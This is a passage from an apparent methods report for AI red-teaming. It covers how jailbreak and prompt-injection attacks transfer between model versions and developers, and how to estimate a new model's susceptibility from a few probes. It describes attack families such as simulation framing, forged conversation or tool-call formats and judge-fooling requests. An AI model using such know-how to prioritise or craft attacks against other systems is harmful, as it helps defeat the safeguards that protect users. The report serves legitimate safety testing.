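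They call a flaw a persistent blind spot if that share stays high in every version. One example is log injection, in which a program copies a user's text into its activity log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries. Nearly all the working programs had this flaw, whichever model wrote them. A regression anomaly is a flaw that gets worse in a later version. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs had almost no integer overflow, an arithmetic error, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's had the highest rate of it among the newest models.

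An improving average can mask regressions like this, since every family's newest models wrote more secure working code overall than its first ones did. Some regressions came from newer models writing more sophisticated code. In one task, earlier models wrote a plain text search, while newer ones from three developers wrote code that accepted complex search patterns, which an attacker can use to tie up the computer.

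The rates themselves shouldn't be applied to jailbreaks, because nobody was trying to trick these models, and a developer has a more pressing reason to fix a known jailbreak than to fix a model that writes careless code. But the distinction fits what happened to GPTFuzz on GPT-4. The rejection rate rose from 21% to 34% to 54% over three versions, so the attack seemed to be losing its effect, but the rate then fell to 14%. A team that had removed the attack from its tests in January 2024 would have missed its return in April.

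Testers can label each attack by its results on all previous versions. An attack that has worked on every version so far should be near the top of the list for the next one. An attack that worked, failed and then worked again should stay on the list even after it next fails. Rerunning a small random sample of the attacks that have failed on several versions in a row takes little effort at each release, and can reveal that some have started working again.

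### A starting probability

A tester needs to estimate how likely an attack that worked on the last version is to work on the new one. The best source is the team's own record of the previous release. If 40 attacks worked on the version before last and 6 of them still worked on the last version, the starting estimate is 15%.

Counting the old attacks that fail on a new model requires a control, because attacks can also fail by chance on a model that hasn't changed. To distinguish fixes from chance failures, testers should rerun the old attacks on the old model at the same time as on the new one, with the same number of tries and the same judge.

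A team without such a record can get limits from published overall rates. Let a be the share of a test set that worked on the old model and b the share that works on the new one. The attacks that worked on both can't make up more than b of the set, so the share of old successes that survive is at most

b / a.

For OpenAI's cyber tests, this gives 8.5 / 41, or 21%, if every unrefused request counts as a success. For Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, it gives 2.0 / 5.5, or 36%, assuming both models faced the same scenarios. The true figures could be much lower, since the new model may have failed on some prompts that the old model resisted.

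When both rates are high, there is also a lower limit, because the two groups of successes have to overlap. The share that survives is at least

(a + b − 1) / a.

When attacked with GPTFuzz, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 failed to reject 85.6% of requests and the January 2024 version failed to reject 75%. The January version therefore failed to reject at least 71% of the requests that the June version had failed to reject, though the prompts that succeeded may have differed.

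A defensible starting estimate is a 20% or so chance that a stored prompt will work on a successor whose developer reports substantial new work against jailbreaks. This is close to the upper limit for OpenAI's tests, so it may be too high, but missing a working attack usually does more harm than running one that no longer works. The GPT-3.5 figures support starting at 50% or more for a minor update, or when the developer reports no such work. For a procedure that writes new prompts for each target, the success rate on the previous version is a better guide than either number, because the procedure doesn't depend on any one prompt still working.

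The 20% is a rough judgment from two pairs of models, and testers should let early results move it quickly. One way is to treat the survival rate as uncertain and describe it with a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 4. This has a mean of 20% and puts 90% of the probability between about 1% and 53%. After n old attacks have been tried on the new model and x have worked, the estimate becomes

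(1 + x) / (5 + n).

If 1 of the first 20 works, the estimate for the rest falls to 2 / 25, or 8%. If 8 work, it rises to 9 / 25, or 36%. The formula treats the 20 attacks as a random sample of independent cases. Twenty versions of one template tend to succeed or fail together, so they give little more information than a single test. The first 20 should therefore come from many attack groups.

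## Which attacks carry over from one model to another

An attack record usually covers models from several developers, so many of its attacks have only worked on a competitor's model. To decide whether to try them on a new model, testers need to know how attacks transfer between different developers' models. The best evidence comes from two public competitions on the platform run by Gray Swan, whose prompt injection benchmark Anthropic uses. After each competition, researchers took attacks that had broken one model and tried them on the others.

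### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in March and April 2025 to get AI agents to break their own rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, such as a medical office where the goal was to obtain another patient's records. Participants could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it read, and they didn't know which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every scenario.

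The organizers filtered these successful attacks with a stricter judge and took up to five for each combination of model and scenario, which gave a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the maximum was 4,840, so each model supplied a nearly equal share.

They then ran the benchmark on 19 models. Two of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so the organizers were in the same position as someone testing a new model. The old attacks worked well on both. Across all 19 models, a single query broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. The ten-query result may add little to the single-query result, because if each query had an independent 20% chance of success, ten would produce at least one success 89% of the time. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou says that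 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

Attacks that broke more robust models tended to break less robust ones too. Models from the same developer also had similar weaknesses, and attacks transferred well between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. This supports using a predecessor's results as the first guide to a new model. Some of the similarity may arise because models from one developer are often about equally robust, rather than because they share particular weaknesses.

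### The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Every attack was a prompt injection, and in most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

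The organizers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on each of 15 models: the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without reasoning first. Four of the models can't process images, so they received only 2,449 of the attacks. The table shows how attacks from some of the source models performed.

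| Source model | Attacks rerun | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Comparing attacks from different source models is fairer when the target stays the same. Across the whole benchmark, 53% of attacks worked on Qwen and 2.5% on Opus. Because Qwen is a much easier target, comparing how Opus attacks did on Qwen with how Qwen attacks did on Opus exaggerates the difference between the attacks. On Opus, attacks from Sonnet did better than those from GPT-5, and attacks from Qwen did worst. On the more vulnerable models, the ranges for Opus attacks and Qwen attacks overlap, so the source matters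 most when the target is robust.

The benchmark attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is biased against the older model, because 344 of the attacks were chosen for having broken it. But even if all 344 had worked again, the attacks chosen for having broken other models would still have succeeded about 37% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those same attacks can't have succeeded more than about 18% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, so most of the improvement is real. At most 16 / 45, or 36%, of the attacks that worked on the old model in the rerun also worked on the new one. The upper limit is the same for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

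### The source model as evidence about an attack

These results suggest a practical rule: to judge how promising a known attack is, look at the most robust model it has broken. A simple example shows why this should work. Suppose 10% of the attacks in a record are strong and succeed half the time on any model. The other 90% succeed half the time on a weak model but only 1% of the time on a robust one. If an attack has worked on the weak model, the chance that it is strong is still 10%, because both kinds work equally often there. If it has worked on the robust model, the chance that it is strong is

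(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 85%.

The rule only works if the source models differ in robustness, and current models still do. In a November 2026 challenge with 24 models, listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

However, the rule only ranks attacks and doesn't give their probability of success. The range of 44% to 81% applies to models released in 2025, and a new model may resist nearly everything in an old collection. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models already score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. Developers also receive the attacks made on their models in competitions and can train against them.

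### Other explanations for the pattern

Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see an attack work on one model and adapt it for another. If someone develops an attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and then breaks Opus with it, the benchmark may list it as an Opus attack. Its later success on Gemini isn't evidence that Opus attacks carry over, because it was developed on Gemini. This kind of reuse could inflate the success rates of Opus attacks on weaker models, but it can't explain why attacks from Qwen failed on Opus.

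Reuse also means that the 44 Opus attacks may amount to far fewer separate ideas. The organizers removed only exact duplicates, so an attack with one word changed counted as new, and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, raises the same concern about large red-team collections. Even if all 44 attacks were independent and each had a 60% chance of success, the measured success rate would often fall anywhere from 45% to 75%. The differences between targets in the Opus row are therefore weak evidence about which of those models is more vulnerable.

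Attacks that broke Opus may transfer well because they come from easy scenarios. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, while they broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Suppose there are 40 scenarios with nine attacks each. In ten easy scenarios, every attack works on both a robust and a weak model, and in the other 30, every attack works only on the weak one. All 90 attacks found on the robust model would transfer to the weak one, but only 90 of the 360 found on the weak model, or 25%, would transfer to the robust one. The transfer rates would differ sharply even though no attack was better than any other.

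This probably explains part of the 2026 pattern but not all of it. The 276 Qwen attacks averaged about seven per scenario, so dozens of them probably came from scenarios in which someone broke Opus. Yet at most one of the 276 worked on Opus, where the success rate rounded to 0%. The 2025 competition is better evidence, because participants broke every model in every scenario and the benchmark drew almost equally from all scenarios. Attacks on robust models still transferred better. A team can run the same check on its own records by comparing only attacks from the same scenario.

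The number of attempts varied by model, with about 12,000 against Opus and 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of attackers and the success rate. The attackers' skill may matter more than their number. If only the best participants could break Opus, then an attack's source model partly indicates how skilled its author was. A tester can still use the source model to decide which attacks to try first, because a skilled author's attack is worth trying early.

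Most of the benchmark's attacks come from weak models. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 344 and Opus 44, and seven models outside the Claude, GPT and Grok families supplied 70% of the total. This imbalance doesn't affect a comparison between two source models, but it changes every overall transfer rate. Suppose 60% of attacks from robust models and 20% of attacks from weak ones succeed on a target. The overall rate would be 24% if robust models supplied a tenth of the sample, and 40% if they supplied half. Testers should therefore report results by source model and use the same mix of attacks when comparing two targets.

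In the rerun, the overall attack success rate for each competition model includes attacks that had already broken that model. Opus's rate of 2.5% is about 67 successes, and at least 22 of them came from the 44 attacks that had already broken it. Attacks from other models therefore worked on Opus at most about 1.7% of the time.

Many attacks failed when repeated on the model they were found on, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Each attack was tried only once per target, so some apparent failures to transfer are due to chance. The rerun on the source model serves as the control. If a group of attacks works 60% of the time when repeated on its source model and 30% of the time on a new model, the success rate fell by half, not by the 70% you would get by assuming every attack works on its source.

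Some attacks are counted as successes only because they fooled the automated judge. In a 2025 scenario that forbade the agent to speak French, one participant had it repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the judge accepted this as French. Such attacks may transfer unusually well because a model is unlikely to refuse such harmless requests. The stricter judge probably removed many of them from the benchmark, but testers should still read a few responses from any attack that succeeds on every model.

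None of these explanations accounts for the poor results of weak-model attacks on robust targets, and that half of the rule is more useful to a developer with a well-defended model. The high success of Opus attacks on other models is less certain. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the same account of which attacks transfer, but it is not independent confirmation because CAISI also worked on the 2026 paper.

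### Evidence from outside the competitions

Automated attacks avoid the problem of participants who carry ideas from one model to another. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used a program to generate 10,000 suffixes for each of four small models. A suffix is a short string of mostly meaningless text, added to a harmful request, that the program optimizes against a particular model. Suffixes optimized against a Llama 3.2 model worked better on a less robust Qwen 2.5 model than Qwen suffixes did on Llama. This comparison changes both the source and the target, so some of the difference must come from Qwen being easier to break.

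*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) tested attack templates from different source models on a target with 8 billion parameters. Templates from a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 92% of the time within four tries, compared with 82% for templates from a 20-billion-parameter model. Templates from the source model that was harder to attack thus had a modest advantage on this weak target. Templates from the smaller models did much worse on a target with 120 billion parameters.

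The paper also reports results for 40 attacks that were developed on one open model and sent unchanged to commercial models. Claude Opus flatly refused 26 and Claude Sonnet 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each refused at most four that way. How promising the attacks looked would therefore have depended heavily on which company's model was tested next.

An attack's success on one model is some evidence that it will work on another, even an unrelated one. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed a collection of prompt injections, written against other models, on gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B. If the two models' weaknesses had been independent, about 8 attacks would have been expected to work on both, but 62 did. Most of this overlap probably reflects the type of attack. Attacks that imitated the format of conversation turns or tool calls made up at least 90% of the successes on each model, while encoded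 or disguised instructions worked about 0.4% of the time. A tester can therefore make a useful prediction from an attack's type alone.

An attack can also fail to transfer when the model stays the same but the agent program changes. *INFUSE* (2026) took attacks that had broken models inside one coding agent program and replayed them on the same models inside two others, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22%) worked. Some of the failures may be due to chance, but there were enough that a source model's entry in the attack record should also name the agent program. An attack that fails in a new program may still work on the new model in the original program.

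### Universal attack groups

Some attacks work on many models and in many scenarios with only a sentence or a few words changed. Both competitions looked for them by converting each successful attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and linking attacks whose lists were very similar. Each group of linked attacks probably shares a template.

Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of attacks that each covered at least three scenarios. The largest group contains 63 attacks that present the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In the 2025 competition, a single template broke 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

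A group that has worked this widely belongs near the top of a test list, but testers should count it as one idea. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest 2026 group. The number of models a template has broken also depends on how many its author tried it on, so a template that worked on nine models isn't necessarily better than one that worked on three. To compare them, testers also need the failures, or a rerun of both templates on the same models. A few attacks from each group, spread over different scenarios, will usually show whether the template still works before testers run the rest.

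### Attacks that transferred poorly in 2024

Attacks transferred far less in two 2024 papers than in the competitions. Both papers studied attacks that a program optimizes against the internal workings of particular models.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images to jailbreak models that accept both pictures and text, using more than 40 open models. The images always jailbroke the models they were optimized against but almost never jailbroke another, even when a single image was optimized against eight models at once.

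Image attacks did transfer partially between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same components and one received extra training data, an image optimized against one raised the other's score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Further training weakened the effect. An image optimized against a model after one pass through its training data brought that model's score to only about 40% after three passes, compared with 30% without an attack. Strong transfer required optimizing against eight models that were all very similar to the target. For this type of attack, even a routine update may remove an inherited vulnerability.

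*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested optimized suffixes on 13 open models, measuring the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it. Transfer was inconsistent, and suffixes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version and vice versa. The paper reproduced earlier results on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4, where the early work with Vicuna and Guanaco had reported success rates above 45%.

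Optimizing against robust models didn't help either. Suffixes optimized for the larger Llama 2 model raised the success rate on that model by an average of only 4 percentage points. This is consistent with the rule about robust sources, which applies only to attacks that succeeded on a robust model, not to those merely optimized against one.

Later work has mostly confirmed the result for suffixes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimized suffixes on a small Qwen3 model and kept the cases where they worked. In those cases, the suffixes succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen3 models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For these attacks, model family predicts transfer better than the source model's robustness does.

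In a follow-up to the image study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimized text suffixes against pairs of models from the same collection. Transfer depended heavily on the target. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model outside the pair and never on another, so the models that had resisted transferred images were not resistant to transferred attacks in general. The researchers attribute the difference between image and text attacks to how models represent images internally. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, then reported images that transfer from a single source model to other open models and to small commercial ones. The 2024 failures thus reflect the optimization methods of the time, and testers can no longer assume that an image jailbreak from another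 model will fail.

The competition attacks transferred much better than optimized strings, possibly because people wrote most of them in words that any model can read. An attack record should include whether a person wrote the attack or a program optimized it. Because a developer has access to the new model's internal workings, it can rerun the optimization on that model, which is a much better test than replaying strings optimized for a different one.

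## Estimating a new model's overall susceptibility from a few prompts

The same attacks can succeed often on one model and rarely on another, so testers want to estimate the new model's overall susceptibility before they rank individual attacks. The estimate doesn't identify which attacks will work, but it helps a team decide which of several models or configurations to test first and whether to raise or lower its predicted success rates for all the attacks in the record.

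The simplest method is direct sampling. The tester picks a few attacks at random, sends them to the model as probe prompts, and counts the successes. Estimates from small samples are very noisy. If half of all attacks would succeed, an estimate from five independent probes will be off by 19 percentage points on average, and one from 50 probes by about 6. Other methods try to get a more accurate estimate from the same number of probes by using results from earlier models.

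### From responses to a map

Helm and colleagues use the Data Kernel Perspective Space, a method that maps models so that those with similar responses are close together. They call this arrangement a behavioral geometry. The method requires only the text that the models produce, not access to their internal representations.

The tester sends the probe prompts to the new model and looks up the earlier models' stored responses to the same prompts. An embedding model then converts each response into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. If a model answered a prompt several times, the tester averages the vectors of those answers, so that each model has one vector per prompt.

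The next step is to measure how far apart the models are. For models A and B and m probe prompts, the distance is

D(A, B) = √( (‖a₁ − b₁‖² + … + ‖aₘ − bₘ‖²) / m ),

where a₁ is A's average vector for the first prompt, b₁ is B's, and the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. Dividing by m keeps distances comparable when the number of probes changes.

Multidimensional scaling then places each model on a map so that distances on the map match the measured distances as closely as possible. Each position has only a few coordinates, eight in most of these experiments, whereas a vector may contain thousands of numbers. Finally, the tester predicts the new model's success rate from the known rates of nearby models, for example by averaging the rates of the five nearest.

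Here is a small invented example with two earlier models, one new model and two probes. The vectors have only two numbers each.

| Model | Vector for probe 1 | Vector for probe 2 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 20% |
| B | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 60% |
| New | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ? |

The new model's distance from A is √((1² + 1²) / 2) = 1, and its distance from B is √((3² + 3²) / 2) = 3. A and B are √((4² + 4²) / 2) = 4 apart. These distances fit on a straight line, with A at 0, the new model at 1 and B at 4. The simplest prediction is the rate of the nearest neighbor, A, which is 20%. Fitting a line through the two known rates gives 30%, because the new model is a quarter of the way from A to B. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) tested both approaches on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and medical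 questions, and found that fitting a line was more accurate.

The map depends only on the vectors, so nobody has to judge the new model's responses. This is useful when judging takes an expert's time. If the responses have been judged, the tester can combine the map's prediction with the success rate among the probes. In the jailbreak study, Helm and colleagues used a weighted average of the two and chose the weights by testing them on the earlier models. The success rate got 11% of the weight with one probe and 73% with 50 probes.

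### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, which comes from the analysis of exam results, ignores the wording of responses and uses only whether each attack worked. It gives every attack a strength s and every model a robustness r, and the chance that the attack succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − r))).

The chance that an attack succeeds depends only on the difference between its strength s and the model's robustness r. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. Against a model with r = 2, an attack with s = 1 has a 27% chance and an attack with s = 3 has a 73% chance.

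Testers first estimate the attacks' strengths from the attack record, then use the probes to estimate the new model's robustness. Suppose they send three attacks with strengths 0, 1 and 2, and one succeeds. The best-fitting value of r is about 1.8, because the attacks' chances of success are then 14%, 31% and 55%, which add up to the one success they observed. Testers then estimate overall susceptibility by averaging P over all the attacks in the record. If every probe fails, no finite value of r fits best, so testers also need a prior assumption about how robust models usually are.

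The formula gives each attack a probability of success, but it ranks the attacks in the same order for every model, so it can't show that a generally weak attack works well on the new model.

The Rasch model also assumes that all attacks are equally good at separating robust models from susceptible ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, and found that it failed on all eight. The usual remedy is to give each attack a second number, its discrimination a, and replace s − r with a(s − r). At s = 1 and r = 2, the Rasch model gives an attack a 27% chance of success. The chance falls to 12% if a = 2 and rises to 38% if a = 0.5.

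Estimating each prompt's discrimination takes more data than most attack records contain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted discrimination separately on two halves of their models. On HarmBench, the 25 prompts that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other half. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%.

They also found that one robustness number can't describe a model's overall safety. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A robustness estimate from jailbreaks therefore shouldn't be applied to prompt injection, and a high estimate may partly reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests.

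### The test on 79 models

To test the map, Helm and colleagues randomly split their 79 models 200 times into 50 training models, with known success rates, and 29 test models. For each test model, they drew probes at random and predicted its success rate on all 2,622 prompts. One baseline was the average rate of the training models. Another was the average rate of training models from the same provider, or the overall average if there were none.

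Combining the map with the direct count matched or beat the same-provider baseline with as few as two probes. Compared with direct sampling alone, it reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five probes, 2.4 with ten, and 0.3 with 50. These figures use the keyword judge.

The map saves perhaps a few dozen queries compared with running 50 randomly chosen attacks and counting the successes, which does almost as well as the combined method with 50. This comparison is fairer than the study's, which describes ten probes as a 99.6% saving over running all 2,622 prompts. A few dozen queries cost almost nothing for short chat exchanges. The saving would matter more for agents, but the experiment covered only single text responses.

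In the cached-response paper, Helm and colleagues compared the map with the Rasch model on ordinary benchmarks. They held out whole model families, so the predictions never relied on another model in the same family as the test model. The table gives the average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Math, 4 questions | Math, 16 | Math, 64 | Medicine, 4 questions | Medicine, 16 | Medicine, 64 |
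|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier models | 23.4 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 13.1 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Direct sampling | 16.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Rasch model | 13.9 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 15.5 | 7.3 | 3.6 |
| Map alone | 10.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

With four questions, the map was the best of the four methods, but the Rasch model was better at 16 questions in math and at 64 in medicine. The map's error falls more slowly because similar responses don't guarantee similar scores, even with more probes. On translation, the map was still much better than the Rasch model at 64 questions.

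A mathematical proof shows that the map will beat direct sampling given enough earlier models and enough repeated answers to each prompt. One answer per prompt is enough only if the model always answers a given prompt the same way. The proof doesn't cover the jailbreak experiment, which used single answers at temperature 1, where answers vary.

### Harmless probes and different judges

The map can also estimate susceptibility without attacking the new model. The 2,622 prompts include 254 harmless ones written in a style similar to the attacks. In a separate test, Helm and colleagues built maps from 70 probes in a single category, such as financial fraud or hate speech, and used each map to predict success rates in the other categories. Maps built from harmless probes predicted about as well as those from the median harmful category.

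This could help testers who are not allowed to send harmful requests, or who might have their accounts suspended for doing so. For anyone else, 70 real attacks would be more informative, since counting how many succeed gives an estimate with an average error of about 5 points at most. The result also suggests that the map mostly captures a model's general willingness to answer, not its weaknesses on particular subjects.

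The keyword judge and GPT-4o-mini ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but their success rates differed. On a sample of 493 prompts, the average rate was 51% with the keyword judge and 23% with GPT-4o-mini. The average gap for an individual model was 29 points, almost the same as the gap between the averages, so the keyword judge must have given nearly every model a higher rate. With five probes, the map identified the most susceptible quarter of models better than direct sampling under either judge, with an AUPRC of 0.67 against 0.59 for the keyword judge and 0.66 against 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini.

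Testers can therefore change the judge without changing the map, but they need new success rates for the earlier models. Agreement between the judges doesn't show that either is right. Both counted an empty response as a refusal, and the study limited responses to 512 tokens. A model that reasons at length may have run out of tokens before answering and looked safer than it was.

The rates also include the harmless prompts, so answering harmless questions can raise a model's apparent susceptibility by up to 10 points. The attacks came from multi-turn conversations, but the researchers sent only the last message of each. A model may refuse that message on its own but comply with it after the earlier turns, so the results don't establish how well the method predicts susceptibility to multi-turn attacks.

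### Models unlike any in the record

Predicting results for a random split of models is easier than predicting them for a real release. The 79 models include three versions of GPT-4o, and when one is a test model, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the others is a training model. Some training models are also newer than the test models, which never happens with a real release. A test that trained on older models and predicted newer ones would be more convincing.

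A new developer is probably less of a problem than a level of robustness not seen in earlier models. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted scores on ordinary benchmarks from 10% of the questions, using 30 earlier models. They compared random splits with two harder tests. In one they held out a whole model family, and in the other they trained on the weaker half of models and tested on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average errors in percentage points for direct sampling, their best regression method, and a method based on item response theory (the family of models that includes Rasch).

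| Test | Best regression | Item response theory | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| New model family | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Stronger than all earlier models | 10.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |

The regression method was the best of the three on a new family and by far the worst on stronger models. Across 19 benchmarks, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) similarly found in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that no existing method consistently beat direct sampling when new models were stronger than the earlier ones. One method they introduced did so by a modest amount. It predicts the model's result on every question, then corrects the total using its error on the questions the model actually answered.

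For attacks, the equivalent of a stronger model is one that resists more of them than any earlier model did. Developers hope each release will be such a model, but averaging neighbors predicts its success rate badly because the average can't be lower than the lowest neighbor's rate. In the jailbreak study, only three models formed a distinct group with very low attack success rates. A new model of that kind would have at most three close neighbors, so an average over five would include at least two models from outside the group. Attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the three, had a 0.0% success rate, but the model mostly returned short content-filter blocks, so its place on the map may be a poor guide to how the underlying model behaves.

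Direct sampling doesn't have this bias, but it gives only a rough estimate for a very robust model. If 1% of attacks work, 50 random probes will all fail 61% of the time. After 50 failures, the tester knows that the rate is probably below about 6%, but can't tell whether it is 3% or 0.1%.

### One model with 100 system prompts

The map may be more useful to a team that ships one model in many configurations, because the earlier configurations are good predictors of the next. Helm and colleagues repeated their test on the 100 system prompts for Gemma 3 4B, which a language model had written to resemble real uses, including safety rules, personas, tones of voice and specialist roles.

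The combined method again did better than either the map or direct sampling alone. Its AUPRC for finding the most susceptible quarter of configurations was 0.62 with five probes, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with 50. Susceptible configurations of one model were harder to pick out than susceptible models among the 79 different ones, where the AUPRC was 0.84 with ten probes. Even so, ranking configurations with ten probes was far better than ranking them at random.

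A company with 100 configurations could send ten probes to each, 1,000 in total, and start full testing with those that look weakest. This only sets priorities, since some susceptible configurations will look resistant. The evidence comes from one small model, which the researchers chose because its success rate was close to the median of the larger collection. That evidence doesn't show whether ten probes would distinguish between configurations of a model that resists almost everything.

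### When earlier models answered different prompts

The map needs every model's responses to the same probes, and few attack records are that complete. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extended it to models that answered different prompts. The extended method compares responses to similar prompts as well as identical ones, giving more weight to pairs whose prompts are closer in meaning. For example, it can compare one model's response to a request for a phishing email with another model's response to a request for a fake bank letter.

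They tested this on 18 ordinary benchmark tasks. Each model answered its own random questions, and they held out the test model's developer. With one question per task, the new map's average error was 13.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for the original map and 29.2 for direct sampling. With eight questions per task, direct sampling had an error of 9.2 points, lower than either map's, and combining it with the new map reduced the error to 7.3.

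The researchers created gaps in their data by removing results at random, but they point out that real gaps depend on a model's developer, release date and expected performance. The gaps in attack records aren't random either. A red team may have tried its best attacks only on the most robust models, and the ones that needed the fewest resources only on small models. A difference between the attacks might then appear in the method's estimates as a difference between the models. Running even a small common set of probes on every model would reduce this risk.

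### Choosing the probe prompts

The jailbreak study chose its probes at random. The cached-response paper found that random sets of fewer than ten questions differed widely in how well they worked, and for some of them adding the map gave no benefit. Helm and colleagues suggest drawing many candidate sets, building a map of the earlier models from each, and keeping the set whose map best fits those models' known scores. This uses only stored responses, so it requires no new queries, and the tester can reuse the chosen set for later models. In their example with eight math questions, the chosen set had a lower error than the average random one.

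How testers analyze the results matters more than how carefully they choose the prompts. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a regression fitted to 50 random questions had 37% less error than a simple average. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets of questions increased that reduction only to 42%. Both figures come from random splits of similar models.

Testers can also choose each probe in light of the previous answers, as some computerized exams do. With discrimination included in the Rasch model, the information from one probe is

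I = a² × P × (1 − P).

A probe provides the most information when the attack has a 50% chance of success. With a = 1, such a probe provides 0.25 units of information, while one with a 5% chance provides 0.0475, about a fifth as much. Most known attacks have little chance against a robust model, so the most informative probes are usually the strongest attacks in the record.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied this approach to six safety benchmarks. The largest reduction was on AIR-Bench 2024, where they used about six prompts instead of 5,694 (99.9% fewer), and the resulting model ranking still had a correlation above 0.9 with the full results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts chosen this way were enough to recover scores on several benchmarks. But a high correlation is easier to achieve when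 the models differ widely, so these results don't show that six prompts can distinguish two successive versions of one model.

Spagliardi and colleagues also selected fixed sets of prompts for every model, which reduced the number of prompts by 80% to 99.8%. A fixed set may be less efficient for any one model, but the tester can send all the prompts at once and compare the responses directly with those of earlier models.

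With selected probes, the tester can't simply count successes to get the model's overall rate. If the probes are the strongest attacks in the record, the share that works will be higher than that rate. The estimate then depends on the attacks' fitted strengths, which come from earlier models and may be wrong for the new one. When tests are inexpensive, a sensible compromise is to send about 50 randomly chosen attacks for a direct estimate, then add selected strong ones if few or none succeed. When each attempt is expensive, five or ten probes combined with the map or the Rasch model give a useful first estimate if the record contains models about as robust as the new one.

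## Predicting whether a particular attack will succeed

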